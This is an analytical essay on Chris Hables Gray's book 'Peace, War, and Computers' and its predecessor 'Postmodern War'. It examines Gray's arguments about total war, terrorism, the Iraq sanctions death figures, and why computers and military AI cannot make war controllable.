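# Chris Hables Gray's "Peace, War, and Computers" (2005) on information technology and conflict

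## The book and the earlier thesis it builds on

*Peace, War, and Computers* (2005), by Chris Hables Gray, a historian and critic of technology, is about how computers have changed war and how they might promote peace. Routledge published the 213-page book in New York. The title page gives the year as 2005, but the bookseller Booktopia dates the paperback to 26 December 2004. Gray wrote it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the invasion of Iraq. In a 2024 post on the political website Daily Kos, Gray called it the sequel to their first book, *Postmodern War* (1997).

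The book has an introduction and eight chapters. The first four, which Routledge's contents list groups under "The Situation", are "The New Normal Isn't", "Real War and Postmodern Illusions", a chapter on globalization subtitled "Who Will Rule The World?", and "The Politics of Technologies/The Technologies of Politics". The other four, under "The Responses", cover peace movements and opposition to war, political art, citizenship, and Gray's grounds for hope. Only the opening of the first chapter is free to read online. The open sources for the rest are the publisher's summaries and Gray's essays, chiefly *The Crisis of InfoWar* (1998), which compresses the 1997 thesis, and Gray's recent writing on military AI.

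Gray came to the subject through the history of military computing. According to the Lifeboat Foundation, in 1991 they earned a doctorate in History of Consciousness at the University of California, Santa Cruz, with a dissertation on what computers had meant to the American military since 1940, both as weapons and as metaphors. They later edited *The Cyborg Handbook* and wrote *Cyborg Citizen*, on the politics of joining bodies to machines. When *Peace, War and Computers* appeared in 2005, they were teaching at Goddard College and the Union Institute and were an active member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, whose members worried about how their work was used. In its opening chapter, Gray cites the strategist Colin Gray, noting "no relation".

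That chapter begins with TerrorWar, Gray's name for a system in which people can no longer tell war from terror, whether states or others commit it. The idea is new in the sequel, but most of the reasoning behind it dates from 1997.

### From total war to managed war

Gray's 1997 thesis, set out in *Postmodern War*, starts with the claim that between the 1500s and 1945 modern war grew into a complete industrial and scientific system whose goal was effective total war, in which the enemy's whole society becomes a target. The Second World War came close to that goal. Gray lists the bombed cities on both sides, from Warsaw, Rotterdam and Coventry to Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

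Nuclear weapons then made total war between the great powers "suicidal", in Gray's word, because it would destroy whoever started it. The 1998 essay presents this as the first central paradox of contemporary war, since armies had spent four centuries perfecting a kind of fighting that they could no longer risk.

War continued in a new form, which Gray calls postmodern war. The nuclear powers pursued their quarrels through proxies, political struggle and economic competition. Tension between them drove an arms race that maximized weapons development and minimized combat between major powers. Cold wars are as much a part of this system as shooting wars. Gray borrows the strategist Edward Luttwak's definition of a cold war as a conflict that uses every means except overt military force, and adds that the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union was only the most famous example.

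Such wars must never grow into a nuclear exchange, so someone has to keep them within limits. As Gray writes in the sequel's opening chapter, "all postmodern wars have to be managed". Managing them requires information, so soldiers and planners turned to computers, which were supposed to show them the whole battlefield and make strikes precise enough that force would be usable again. They also turned to weapons that join people to machines. An unsigned 1998 notice of *Postmodern War* on the Dutch site Mediamatic put these "cyborg weapons systems" at the centre of Gray's account.

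Gray opens the first chapter of the 1997 book with the Bosnian peace talks of 1995, held at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. American officials took the Bosnian, Croatian and Serbian presidents into what people there called the "Nintendo" room, where a real-time three-dimensional map let them "fly" over the disputed land. The map helped them reach an agreement, but, as the French delegation remarked, it held no data on the ethnic origin of the people living there, which was what the war was about.

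Gray considers the omission typical and writes flatly that war "cannot be managed". Gray deliberately builds the thesis on the contradiction that war after 1945 has to be managed but can't be.

The earlier steps are not especially controversial. It is close to standard opinion among strategists that nuclear weapons deter nuclear powers from all-out war with one another. The record since 1945 is consistent with this, but also with other explanations, such as trade, alliances or the memory of two world wars. Gray also allows that large-scale, high-intensity war could always break out, which makes the thesis sensible and rather hard to refute. The distinctive part is the last step, the turn to computers. It is a claim about what militaries wanted, so it needs support from documents.

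### The Strategic Computing Program

Gray's best document is *Strategic Computing*, the plan that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, issued on 28 October 1983. It laid out a programme to build "machine intelligence" at a cost of about $600 million over the first five years. Three military applications were meant to drive the research: an autonomous vehicle, a "pilot's associate" to help fly a combat aircraft, and a battle-management system for an aircraft-carrier group. Each needed some mix of machine vision, speech recognition, natural language and expert systems (programs that turn a specialist's knowledge into rules). Further ahead, the planners imagined "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on reconnaissance and attack missions.

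DARPA justified the plan by arguing that military situations were becoming less predictable and that computers with fixed logic coped badly with them. It gave the example of a radar, used in a recent conflict, that could track aircraft automatically. The other side had the same radar and found a way to defeat it. Four aircraft approached in a group and split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost them all. Programmers at home wrote a fix and flew it out to the field, but even a crash effort took several days. DARPA concluded that the forces needed machines that could adapt by themselves.

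Gray attributes nearly the same reasoning to the postmodern military. The planners saw that war escaped their control and responded by asking for more computing. In their closing pages, they also hoped that the new systems would defend against massed forces and so "diminish the likelihood of major conflict", as one would expect from people trying to keep war below the nuclear threshold.

Douglas Kellner, drawing on Gray's critique in *The Politics and Costs of Postmodern War in the Age of Bush*, says the programme promoted the view that machines could largely or totally take over many critical decisions. That is stronger than DARPA's wording. DARPA expected machines to do complex tasks "with little human intervention, or even with complete autonomy", but left people to define objectives and make the weightier judgments. The exception was defence against nuclear missiles, where DARPA thought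 speed would probably force almost complete reliance on automation. Kellner also reprints a list of military projects that Gray compiled in 1989, ranging from smart torpedoes to a robot the Army hoped to have for decontaminating the dead, burying them and marking their graves.

The programme's history makes it difficult to use the plan as evidence of motive. Emma Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, recounts that DARPA staff were split. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to fund a broad base of technology and let uses emerge. The director, Robert Cooper, wanted to specify military applications at the start, partly because Congress had made the money depend on concrete objectives. The first version, in May 1983, was closer to Kahn's approach, and Cooper rewrote it for the October version. Japan's Fifth Generation computer project, announced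 in 1982, had also alarmed officials in Washington. The autonomous vehicle and the other military applications were therefore partly a sales pitch, and the funding was partly motivated by industrial rivalry. The budget supports this interpretation, since $48 million of the $295 million that DARPA provisionally budgeted for the first three years was for military applications, and most of the rest was for general technology and infrastructure.

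This weakens the case for a simple progression from nuclear stalemate to military AI, but it doesn't refute Gray's reading. Gray counts economic competition as a form of postmodern conflict, and a pitch shows what the sellers thought the buyer wanted to hear.

The programme fell well short of its engineering goals. Salisbury reports that DARPA spent over $1 billion on it between 1983 and 1993. Saul Amarel, who took over the computing office in 1985, doubted that general-purpose AI was feasible and narrowed the goals. A vision system built for navigation would not transfer to manufacturing, and more computing power did not solve the problem. By 1990 the original AI aims had disappeared. Speech and language research did better and found military and commercial users.

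That failure does not prove that Gray was right about computers and war, because the programme relied on the methods and machines of the 1980s. Armed forces have since used AI in war. Gray's *AI, Sacred Violence, and War* (2025) covers Israeli systems such as Gospel and Lavender, and Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* (2026) describes AI's role in the US-Israeli war with Iran. Gray's stronger claim was always about war, so better computers do not refute it, or at least do not settle whether it is right.

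### Does the thesis need the word "postmodern"?

Gray defends the label "postmodern" in the first chapter of the 1997 book, which lists more than twenty alternatives, including permanent war, technowar, hyperreal war, neocortical warfare and the "pure war" of Paul Virilio and Sylvère Lotringer. Gray rejects "pure war", arguing that the war of 1939–45 was already as pure as war gets and that what followed was confused, squalid and indecisive. Gray gives two reasons for choosing "postmodern". First, military historians already use "modern war" for a period usually running from the 1500s to some point in the twentieth century, so whatever replaced it must be post-modern. Second, Gray thinks descriptions of the postmodern in art, literature, economics and philosophy are similar enough to suggest one systematic change, with information as its "central sign".

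Philip Hammond, in *Media, War and Postmodernity*, finds little agreement among scholars about what is distinctively postmodern in recent war. Some use the term for the high-tech campaigns of rich states, with the 1991 Gulf War as the model, while others use it for wars inside collapsing states, such as those in the former Yugoslavia, fought with fairly simple weapons. Hammond also distinguishes writers who focus on technology, including Gray and the political theorist James Der Derian, from those who focus on changes in politics and the nation-state, and finds that the two groups almost never acknowledge each other.

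Hammond objects to the technological camp that Western armies are more high-tech than ever, but this is no reason to call their wars postmodern. Enthusiasm for military machines could just as well express a rationalist, technocratic outlook, which is thoroughly modern. He still calls recent wars postmodern, but for a different reason. He argues that when the Cold War ended, Western societies lost their "grand narratives", the large stories of progress that gave them a purpose, and their leaders have looked for a substitute in intervention abroad.

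This complaint is only half fair to Gray. The passages Hammond quotes to show technological determinism are Der Derian's. Gray says explicitly that computers are not the only thing changing war, and their opening examples include Haiti, the Caucasus and the Zapatista rising in Mexico as well as the Gulf. Hammond also dates the start of postmodern war to around 1990, while Gray dates it to 1945.

Still, the point about modernity is sound, and Gray's own history supports it. Gray traces the belief that war can be run as a science back to at least the 1500s, the same point at which Gray starts modern war, so the Pentagon's faith in computers continues an old modern habit. The break of 1945 came from the bomb. If "postmodern war" is read as "war since 1945", the argument about total war, proxies and management stays the same. That reading loses only the second reason, the kinship between war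 and postmodern art or philosophy, for which the opening chapter offers little beyond Gray's sense that the resemblances are strong enough. The label is a convenient name for a period, which is all the thesis needs. It has not won general acceptance, and an essay in Triple Ampersand (2025) lists it beside "hybrid warfare", "degenerate warfare" and several others.

### Reception

Francis A. Beer (1997) reviewed *Postmodern War* for the *American Political Science Review*. The *Publishers Weekly* reviewer thought Gray was most effective on how the American military developed its ideas of planning and management after the Second World War, but complained that the postmodern style would shut out most readers. The reviewer also found the ending, in which people undo war by changing how they talk about it and how they act, close to a restatement of "give peace a chance". Noortje Marres, in *Mediamatic*,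 called the book "a clear, sharp study".

The most searching criticism came late, in Clay Spinuzzi's 2010 blog post *Reading :: Postmodern War*, which lists errors that he attributes to anger. Gray confuses netwar, the RAND analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt's term for conflict waged by networked groups, with network-centric warfare, which links up regular forces. Gray also misstates the views of the sociologist Bruno Latour and scoffs at the idea of a real threat from Third World states. Spinuzzi answers the latter with the network through which the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan spread nuclear technology. (Spinuzzi also makes an error, naming Shiva instead of Krishna as the god of the Bhagavad Gita.) The errors are a reason to check Gray's details, and the one about netwar matters most because it concerns the doctrines Gray set out to criticise, but they do not affect the argument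 about total war. Spinuzzi thinks some of Gray's generalisations have lasted well, such as that peace is now the main moral justification for war and that wars can only be won politically.

Reviews of the 2005 sequel are scarce, and scholarly ones are hard to find. The best-known verdict is Der Derian's endorsement on Routledge's page for the book. He writes that Gray "brilliantly dissects the morbidity of the TerrorWars" and finds hope where others want people to see only fear and a permanent state of war. His praise is weak evidence of quality, because he works on the same subject from a similar position and publishers do not print unfavourable endorsements. It does suggest that a sympathetic colleague thought the new book had moved beyond the old one in its treatment of terror and its programme for peace.

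## War and terror after 11 September 2001

Gray opens *Peace, War, and Computers* with the claim that war "has become indistinguishable from terror" and spends the rest of the first chapter arguing for it. The argument starts with the history of the word "terrorism", then covers the bombing of cities, the technology within reach of small groups, and American strategy after the Cold War.

### From the guillotine to TerrorWar

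"Terror" is an old word for great fear. "Terrorism" acquired its political sense in 1795, when it meant "government by intimidation" and brought to mind the guillotines of the French Revolution. People later came to use it mainly for violence against governments. Gray takes this history to show that the word can apply to governments as well as rebels.

Governments have tried to narrow the meaning of "terrorism". Gray finds dozens of official definitions in the United States alone, and a college reader that opens with nine, almost all of which could cover any war. The FBI defines terrorism by the unlawful use of force, and the Israeli government by killing citizens or trying to. Gray thinks both definitions fit many of the American and Israeli governments' own acts. The State Department avoids this problem by limiting terrorism to "subnational groups or clandestine agents". Jaggar, in *What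 is Terrorism, Why Is It Wrong*, objects to the same wording because it makes state terrorism impossible by definition.

The FBI example is weaker than Gray supposes, because the word "unlawful" lets a government answer that its own force is legal. The media critics Herman and Peterson, writing soon after the attacks, used a better example from the U.S. Code, which covers dangerous acts "intended to intimidate or coerce a civilian population". They argued that the bombing of Iraq and the sanctions against it in the 1990s met that description.

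Gray's main authorities on the word "terrorism" are Joseba Zulaika and William Douglass, two anthropologists who lived among the Basques and wrote *Terror and Taboo* (1997). They thought the term circular and nearly useless as a description, but powerful in its effects. In their view, once officials have named a terrorist, counterterrorism looks like the only prudent response, and it produces more of the violence the label was meant to describe. They concluded that terrorism had become a main reason for American policy, so "its perpetuation seems guaranteed". This proved a good forecast. Writers for the Carnegie Council, looking at the first months of Barack Obama's presidency, also attributed the persistence of the war on terror to the power of its story. Gray adds the writer Grenville Byford's remark that a war against a common noun such as terrorism can't end in the enemy's surrender,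 as a war against a proper noun such as Germany can.

If "terrorism" is as empty a word as Zulaika and Douglass thought, then the statement that war is terrorism is empty too, a problem Gray does not address. Gray needs the word to mean something, and the only meaning in the chapter is the old one, coercion by great fear.

According to Gray, soldiers mostly killed other soldiers until they had weapons that could kill indiscriminately at a distance. Gunners then brought the terror of the front line to Atlanta and Paris, and bomber crews brought it to Shanghai, Guernica and Barcelona. Italy and Germany pioneered air attacks on civilians, and the Allies perfected them in the Second World War. Gray follows the historian Michael Sherry, who argued that the Allies' technological fanaticism matched the political fanaticism of the Axis. In this view, the Allies destroyed cities largely because they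 had built the means to do it. Sherry thought the evil of American bombing was peculiarly modern because it "seemed so inadvertent", the result of fears, unexamined assumptions and a series of separate decisions. This supports Gray's case that terror can come from a system and not only from fanatics, but it fits less well with the ordinary idea of a terrorist as someone who chooses victims deliberately.

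Gray argues that Al Qaeda could threaten the United States only by taking over sophisticated technology that others had built. Global communications, commercial airliners and skyscrapers allowed a small network with no army to kill thousands of people in a morning.

Gray concludes from this that "all war is terrorism." The premises support only the narrower claims that states commit terrorism, that they did so on an enormous scale from the air, and that networks can now do it too. To show that all war is terrorism, Gray also has to show that present-day wars generally work by frightening people into submission, and the evidence for that is mostly American. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled his wife's horror at finding that the planners of the Vietnam War wrote in "the language of torturers", with phrases such as "one more turn of the screw". The strategist Colin Gray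 proposed in 2002 that special forces could act as "terrorists in uniform". These quotations are telling, but they come from one country's strategists and describe only some of its methods.

### Wholesale and retail terror

The economist Edward Herman had already tried to bring state violence back into the discussion of terrorism. In his 1982 book *The Real Terror Network*, he replied to the journalist Claire Sterling, who had traced the world's terrorism to Moscow. Herman (1996) explains in *Terrorism* that he called the violence of individuals and small groups "retail" terror and that of states "wholesale" terror, because states can intimidate and kill on a far larger scale. The CIA counted 3,680 deaths from terrorism worldwide between 1968 and 1980. By Herman's figures, the Guatemalan government alone killed more than twenty times as many people between 1978 and 1983.

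Herman also showed how closely the official "terrorist" label followed policy. In July 1985 President Reagan named Iran, Cuba, North Korea, Libya and Nicaragua as terrorist states. He left out the Soviet Union, whose leader he was about to meet, and Syria, which had just helped free American hostages.

Gray accepts Herman's main point that most terror comes from states, but objects to his distinction between retail and wholesale terror. First, the two may look equally wrong to someone who rejects all terror, whether the victim is a beaten child or a bombed city. Second, the technology of complex societies has made it possible for a handful of people to kill thousands, so the gap between networks and states is closing.

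The moral objection does not really address Herman's point. His labels measure capacity, and he wanted them to direct attention to the larger killer, which is compatible with condemning both. Herman and Peterson had already answered Gray's argument about technology: bin Laden's network had no helicopter gunships, offensive missiles or nuclear weapons, and its attack was unique for a non-governmental group. Herman later called it "an extreme outlier" in *On the preeminence of state terrorism*. Gray's statement that such groups now have "the same degree of killing power as nation-states" is plainly wrong of any state with a modern air force, and Gray partly withdraws it in the next paragraph by allowing that states can still do the most damage. His argument still supports the smaller but useful point that the hijackers did not need to build a weapon, because a rich society already had several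 they could use.

### The second Cold War

Gray places the violence after 11 September 2001 in what they call the second Cold War. The first was a balance of terror between two nuclear powers. When that balance collapsed, the United States was left dominant and facing enemies that are "ideas and networks more than nations or civilizations". Most of the fighting is low-intensity conflict, which falls below the level of conventional war and includes insurgency. The occupation of Iraq became a conflict of this kind. Gray finds the American strategy in a series of official reports in which Dick Cheney, Donald Rumsfeld and their colleagues planned for preemptive war, small nuclear weapons to destroy bunkers, and control of space. Gray considers this a policy of terror too, because it aims to make the United States able to threaten anyone anywhere.

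Gray did not coin the name. An American foreign-policy institute had used it in FPRI's *Cold War II* (2001), published a month after the attacks. It also does not fit very well, because the definition of cold war that Gray used in 1997 excludes overt military force, and the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq were overt. In *Globalization at War*, Nederveen Pieterse observes more soundly that the war on terrorism was open-ended in a way that the Cold War was not, though the article also airs baseless suspicions about who knew of the attacks beforehand. The description has also dated. Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the American rivalry with China have made states central again, and people who speak of a second Cold War today usually mean those.

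### Three cases

The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fit Gray's conclusion best. Herman considers the civilian deaths at Hiroshima clearly deliberate, and the American government hoped that the shock would make Japan surrender. This was coercion by great fear, which is terrorism under any definition that does not exempt states. Defenders of the bombings usually argue that they ended the war sooner and saved lives, but that argument concerns whether the bombings were justified. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that terrorism can be justified when its consequences are good on balance, so calling Hiroshima terrorism does not settle whether it was wrong.

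The attacks of 11 September were terrorism on almost any definition, so they test the other half of Gray's equation, "Terror is war." Al Qaeda certainly considered itself at war, and one of its targets, the Pentagon, was a military headquarters, though the hijackers struck it with an airliner full of civilians. But a spectacular crime can also terrify a country, so calling the attacks war was partly a choice. The American government made that choice, with large consequences, as Zulaika and Douglass would have predicted. It is odd that Gray, a critic of the war that followed, uses an equation that makes the choice seem inevitable.

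A submarine that sinks a warship in mid-ocean, with no civilian within a hundred miles, terrifies the sailors aboard. If terrorism is whatever causes great fear, this attack is terrorism. That definition leaves no distinction between Hiroshima and a naval battle, yet Gray wants to use the word to condemn. If terrorism instead means using fear to coerce, whether the sinking counts depends on its purpose. Thomas Schelling, the theorist of nuclear bargaining, distinguished hurting an enemy until he gives in from taking what one wants by force, and a navy that sinks a ship to clear a sea lane is taking what it wants by force.

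Gray could reply that the claim is about whole wars, not single attacks, and that every war now includes some terror. That is more reasonable, but still too broad. The Falklands War of 1982 killed about 900 people, three of them civilians living on the islands.

### Intended and predictable deaths

Just-war theorists, who ask when war is permissible and how soldiers may fight it, would say that Gray ignores intention. They usually appeal to the doctrine of double effect. As McMahan (2009) states it in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, an act that kills innocent people can be permissible if the agent does not intend their deaths. Its defenders also require that the harm not be out of proportion to the good. A terrorist aims at civilians, whereas a pilot who bombs an arms factory aims at the factory and only foresees that people nearby will die. An essay published on E-International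 Relations argues that this contrast seems promising at first, but less so given how many innocent people soldiers knowingly kill.

Gray replies that the civilian deaths from American bombing and Israeli raids are "absolutely predictable", so it is hypocritical to excuse them as collateral damage while condemning every attack by a non-state group. Herman goes further, arguing that when an attack is very likely to kill civilians, their deaths are logically and legally intended. He cites the legal rule that someone who kills a bystander while trying to murder someone else is still guilty of murder.

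Herman's version fails because the murderer in his example already had an unlawful intention, whereas the dispute over bombing is about attacks on targets that soldiers may lawfully hit. New Humanist's *What's wrong with terrorism* also uses the fourth airliner of 11 September to explain the distinction between foreseeing deaths and intending them. Some of the passengers attacked the hijackers, probably knowing that the aircraft would crash and kill everyone on board. They did not intend those deaths, and nobody would call them terrorists.

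Gray's own version is more modest and easier to defend. Predictable deaths are not accidents, and a government that keeps causing them owes more than an expression of regret. Gray's case would be stronger if he defined terrorism to include reckless or negligent force against civilians. A bombing campaign whose planners disregard the people below would then count, and so might much of what Gray most wants to condemn. The definition would still exclude the submarine attack, and it would not make every war terrorism.

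Gray's account of history also creates a problem for their argument. They write that before long-range weapons, the slaughter "usually followed certain rules and was confined to combatants". If that is true, war is not terrorism by nature, and a just-war theorist can ask why armies should not return to those rules. But it may well be false. According to a page on fourth-generation warfare from Defense and the National Interest, until recently most wars killed many more civilians than soldiers, and not always by accident, though the page gives no totals. That would help Gray argue that war has always been terror, but it would undermine their account of how new weapons made it so.

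### The dead of Iraq

Gray's largest recent example is Iraq between the wars of 1991 and 2003. In the book, Gray writes that hundreds of thousands of women, children and old people died under the blockade and bombing. In *War and Information Technology*, an essay for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Gray blames the deaths of 300,000 women and children on the destruction of Iraq's infrastructure in the first Gulf War, and credits the figure to the United Nations, aid groups and a Harvard study.

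Figures like these came from respectable sources. Dyson and Cetorelli (2017), in *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq*, trace how they arose and were later discredited. In 1991 an international team estimated 46,900 excess deaths among children under five in the first eight months of that year. In 1995 a small survey in Baghdad led to an estimate of 567,000 child deaths from sanctions, but interviewers who went back could not confirm many of the deaths. A large Unicef survey in 1999 covered the centre and south of the country, where Saddam Hussein's government supplied the field staff. It put child mortality there at 56 deaths per 1,000 births in the late 1980s and 131 in the late 1990s. Unicef's director said half a million children would have lived if the progress of the 1980s had continued.

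Three big household surveys after the invasion, in 2004, 2006 and 2011, contradicted the 1999 results. All of them put the rate in the later 1990s at around 40 per 1,000, with only a slight rise in 1991. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that the Iraqi government rigged the 1999 results to get the sanctions lifted. The UN quietly revised its own estimates in 2009.

The newer surveys have faults. The organisers of the 2004 survey thought mothers were leaving out dead children and sent interviewers back to every household, but the rate stayed low. In an exchange on ZNetwork, a critic objected that only two of the surveys then under discussion reached back far enough to test the jump in 1991. All three surveys that Dyson and Cetorelli rely on reach back that far. Some campaigners still reject the finding. GICJ's *The boundless attempts to conceal and justify the brutal Sanctions Regime*, for example,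 describes funeral processions for children almost every day. Sadly, one would expect this in a country of Iraq's size even at the lower rate.

So Gray's figures for young children should not be used. The surveys measured deaths under the age of five, so they can't show whether his figures for women and the elderly are right. Gray's trust in the numbers was understandable, since most people trusted them at the time. Supporters of the invasion used them too. For example, Tony Blair told the British inquiry into the war in 2010 that removing Saddam had cut child mortality from 130 per 1,000 to 40. The correction removes Gray's most dramatic example of predictable mass death by blockade, but it does not affect the case from Hiroshima or the fact that bombing and sanctions seriously harmed Iraqis.

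### What the sequel changes

*Peace, War, and Computers* keeps much of the thesis of *Postmodern War* (1997), including the claim that nuclear weapons force governments to manage their wars. Gray's earlier work had also partly anticipated the turn to terror. In *Postmodern War*, Gray warned that weapons of mass destruction were spreading to "grouplets" as well as states, and the 1998 essay described war as returning to forms that were "limited and even terroristic".

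In 1997, Gray described the bombed cities as the high point of total war, before postmodern war replaced it. "Peace, War, and Computers" instead treats them as the beginning of the present system, and so emphasizes continuity across 1945 more than a break. Gray also takes threats from outside the great powers more seriously than in 1997, when, as Spinuzzi complained, Gray treated them as an excuse for larger military budgets. By 2005, Gray still distrusted the budgets but had no doubt that Al Qaeda could kill thousands.

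Gray's 1997 book lists fast worldwide communications and the integration of the world economy among the things that almost contain war. In the sequel, he names globalization and information technology as the two realities that shape the TerrorWar system. The connections that were supposed to restrain war also give a network its reach.

Gray's main addition is the idea of TerrorWar. He places the American government and Al Qaeda inside one system and condemns both by the same standard. A reader in 1997 could accept that war was unmanageable and still think a particular war worth fighting. That position is much harder to hold if all war is terrorism, and Gray, who writes "This has to be the last war," does not try to leave room for it.

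## Why Gray thinks computers cannot make war controllable

Gray wants to abolish war partly because they think nobody can control it, however good the computers are. According to the publisher's summary of *Peace, War and Computers*, the book uses chaos theory to show that postmodern war is "a complex system that cannot be controlled or predicted from outside". Gray explains the reasoning more fully in two essays, *The Crisis of InfoWar* (1998) and *War and Information Technology*, which is about the Iraq war.

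In the 1998 essay, Gray treats war as a complex system, meaning one with many interacting parts whose feedback makes it hard to predict or control. He takes from the anthropologist Gregory Bateson the idea that a part of a system can never fully understand the whole. Feedback can also turn a small event into a huge one, which is known as the "Butterfly Effect". Computers can process more data than people can, but they have the same limits because they are parts of the same system.

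Sunzi, Machiavelli and Clausewitz knew that a commander never has perfect information. Gray thinks planners after 1945 could not risk accepting this, because they had to keep every war below the nuclear threshold, so they kept looking for an information technology that would "save" war.

### What the doctrines promised

In the 1990s the search led to information war, or InfoWar, the doctrine that information, and attacks on it, decide conflicts. General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, called information operations "the fifth dimension of warfare", after land, sea, air and space. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that aircraft hit 150 targets on the first day of the 1991 Gulf War, whereas the Eighth Air Force struck about fifty sets of targets in all of 1943. The magazine said that hitting 1,500 targets in the first hour might soon be possible.

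In *Cyberwar Is Coming!*, Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1993) used "cyberwar" to mean organising military operations around knowing more than the enemy, which is broader than its current meaning of hacking. They compared this advantage to a chess game in which one player sees the whole board and the other sees only his own pieces. Their model was the thirteenth-century Mongol army, whose riders kept distant commanders in daily contact. They thought organisation mattered as much as machines and rejected the idea that robots and autonomous computers would do the fighting. Gray cites them but describes InfoWar as an infatuation with computing power, which is unfair to their view. They did promise, however, that the better-informed side could "disperse the fog of war", which Gray denies is possible.

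The revolution in military affairs (RMA) is the broader claim that new technology, above all computing, has changed how wars are won. Wirtz (2025) explains in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare* that its supporters expected new weapons, organisations and doctrines to combine into a sudden change. Admiral William Owens, one of its keenest supporters, told the Senate in 2001 that American forces could soon watch every vehicle, radar and command post in an area 250 miles across, day and night. In *The Scientific Way of Warfare*, Bousquet finds no real difference between Owens's prediction and the one General William Westmoreland made in 1969, during the Vietnam War. Westmoreland expected computers and data links to find and target enemy forces "almost instantaneously" (quoted in Wood, *The Technical Revolution In Military Affairs*), and thought the automated battlefield was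 no more than ten years away.

In his 1998 essay, Gray had already listed a series of supposed military revolutions. They were game theory and crisis management for nuclear weapons, the electronic battlefield in Vietnam, low-intensity conflict doctrine, the AI weapons that led to the Star Wars missile shield, and then InfoWar. In his view, each started from the same two premises, that war is inevitable and that new information technology wins it.

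The list could now include Project Maven, the Pentagon's main programme for using AI to find targets, which began in 2017. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that Colonel Cukor, who championed it, wanted to stop American forces from killing civilians, allies and their own troops by mistake. L'Homme and Perez (2026) trace the same promise of precision from the laser-guided bombs of the Gulf War to AI in Gaza, and worry that it makes governments more willing to use force. If they are right, the false belief that war can be controlled does harm even when the weapons work.

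Still, past exaggerated promises don't prove that the next one is false. Grossman, in *Book Review*, points out that new weapons have attracted naysayers just as regularly, going back to early reactions to the machine gun. Wirtz adds that much of the RMA did arrive and now looks rather mundane. The pattern Gray found is real, but it shows only that armed forces expect certainty from tools that provide an advantage.

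### Gödel, chaos and the enemy

Gray first argues from mathematics that information has limits. Gray writes that Kurt Gödel (whom Gray calls Hans) proved that any formal information system must be incomplete or contain paradoxes, and that Alonzo Church and Alan Turing extended this to computers. Gray concludes that "the perfect computer is impossible."

Gödel's theorem is narrower than this. It applies to consistent formal systems that have a mechanically checkable list of axioms and can express basic arithmetic, and each such system leaves some true statements about numbers unproved. Church and Turing showed that no single procedure can settle certain general questions, such as whether any given program will ever stop running. These results don't make physical events unpredictable. Astronomers forecast eclipses centuries ahead with computers subject to all these theorems, and identifying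 an aircraft on radar doesn't require proving every truth of arithmetic.

Heisenberg's uncertainty principle does not support Gray's argument either, because its effects are far too small to matter for a tank. Gray says only that these ideas are "related philosophically". That description is fair, and it is a good reason not to base an argument about war on them.

Chaos theory is more relevant. In a chaotic system, small errors in measuring the starting state grow exponentially. If they double every day, measuring a thousand times more precisely extends a useful forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. If war behaves like this, an army that spends enormous sums on sensors will be able to predict only slightly further ahead. Bousquet makes the same point about military information systems but allows that short-term prediction may still be possible.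 Nobody has measured how fast errors grow in a war, so we can't tell from this comparison whether useful forecasts could reach an hour ahead or a month.

Gray's essay also moves too quickly from "unpredictable" to "uncontrollable". A system can be controlled without being predicted far ahead. The F-16 fighter, for example, is aerodynamically unstable, but its flight computer keeps it in the air by making constant small corrections.

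War differs from flying an F-16 mainly because there is an enemy. Bousquet discusses a 1992 article by the historian Alan Beyerchen, who used chaos theory to read Clausewitz and found three sources of unpredictability: chance, the friction by which small mishaps add up, and interaction with an opponent who reacts. Bousquet also reports that Chuck Spinney criticized the Pentagon's networks by comparing them to a thermostat. The planners predict what enemy forces will look like to the sensors, and the system corrects towards that prediction, as a thermostat corrects towards a set temperature. This works until the enemy changes how his forces look, as the four aircraft in DARPA's example did when they defeated the radar by splitting up. Gray's argument would have been shorter and stronger if he had started from the enemy instead of from Gödel.

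Even without perfect information, an army can gain an advantage by having better information than its opponent, as Arquilla and Ronfeldt's chess player does. Gray partly accepts this in the Iraq-war essay, allowing that an army with a narrow faith in its equipment "might win some battles". But Gray thinks such an army will lose all but the easiest wars, and gives Vietnam as evidence, where the Americans had more accurate and more powerful weapons and lost. Better information can therefore be worth having, but it does not make a war controllable. Gray's argument supports the point about control, but Gray sometimes phrases it as though it also showed that better information is not worth having.

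### How the military used complexity theory

Gray also claims that thinking about InfoWar was "almost totally unaffected" by what scientists had learned about complex systems, but this is wrong about the Marines. Their 1989 manual, which Bousquet quotes, told officers not to expect "precise, positive control over events" and to settle for a general framework of order. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command and Control* (1996), published two years before Gray's essay, has a section on complexity, and the Corps still lists it as current doctrine. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Maneuverist No. 3*, Marines came to see war as "a deeply nonlinear phenomenon", a view Gray would have had little reason to dispute, and military schools taught it that way.

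The Pentagon as a whole took a different course. In 1998 Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka proposed network-centric warfare, in which a shared network links sensors, commanders and weapons. They borrowed the language of complexity, including the idea that units would organise themselves from the bottom up. But they also wanted information to approach complete relevance and accuracy, and zero delay.

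Bousquet shows that the two ideas conflict. An ant colony organises itself without any ant having a picture of the whole, whereas Cebrowski's forces needed a complete picture before they could start. In Afghanistan, Predator drones sent live video to headquarters in Florida and to the Pentagon. Soldiers on the ground got little use from it, and senior staff were tempted to manage the fighting from their desks. So Gray was wrong that the military ignored complexity, but right that its leading doctrine still rested on the old hope of control.

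In *Complex Adaptive Systems*, Lawson describes two lessons that American strategists drew from the same science in those years. One group said that nobody can fully predict or control events, so armed forces should absorb shocks and adapt. The other thought the United States could act so fast that it would cause the chaos and leave everyone else to react. The second group's thinking shaped foreign policy after 11 September, and Lawson does not believe it worked. The obvious example is Iraq, where the low-intensity conflict that followed the invasion "wasn't part of the U.S. strategy", as Gray notes in the opening chapter of *Peace, War and Computers*.

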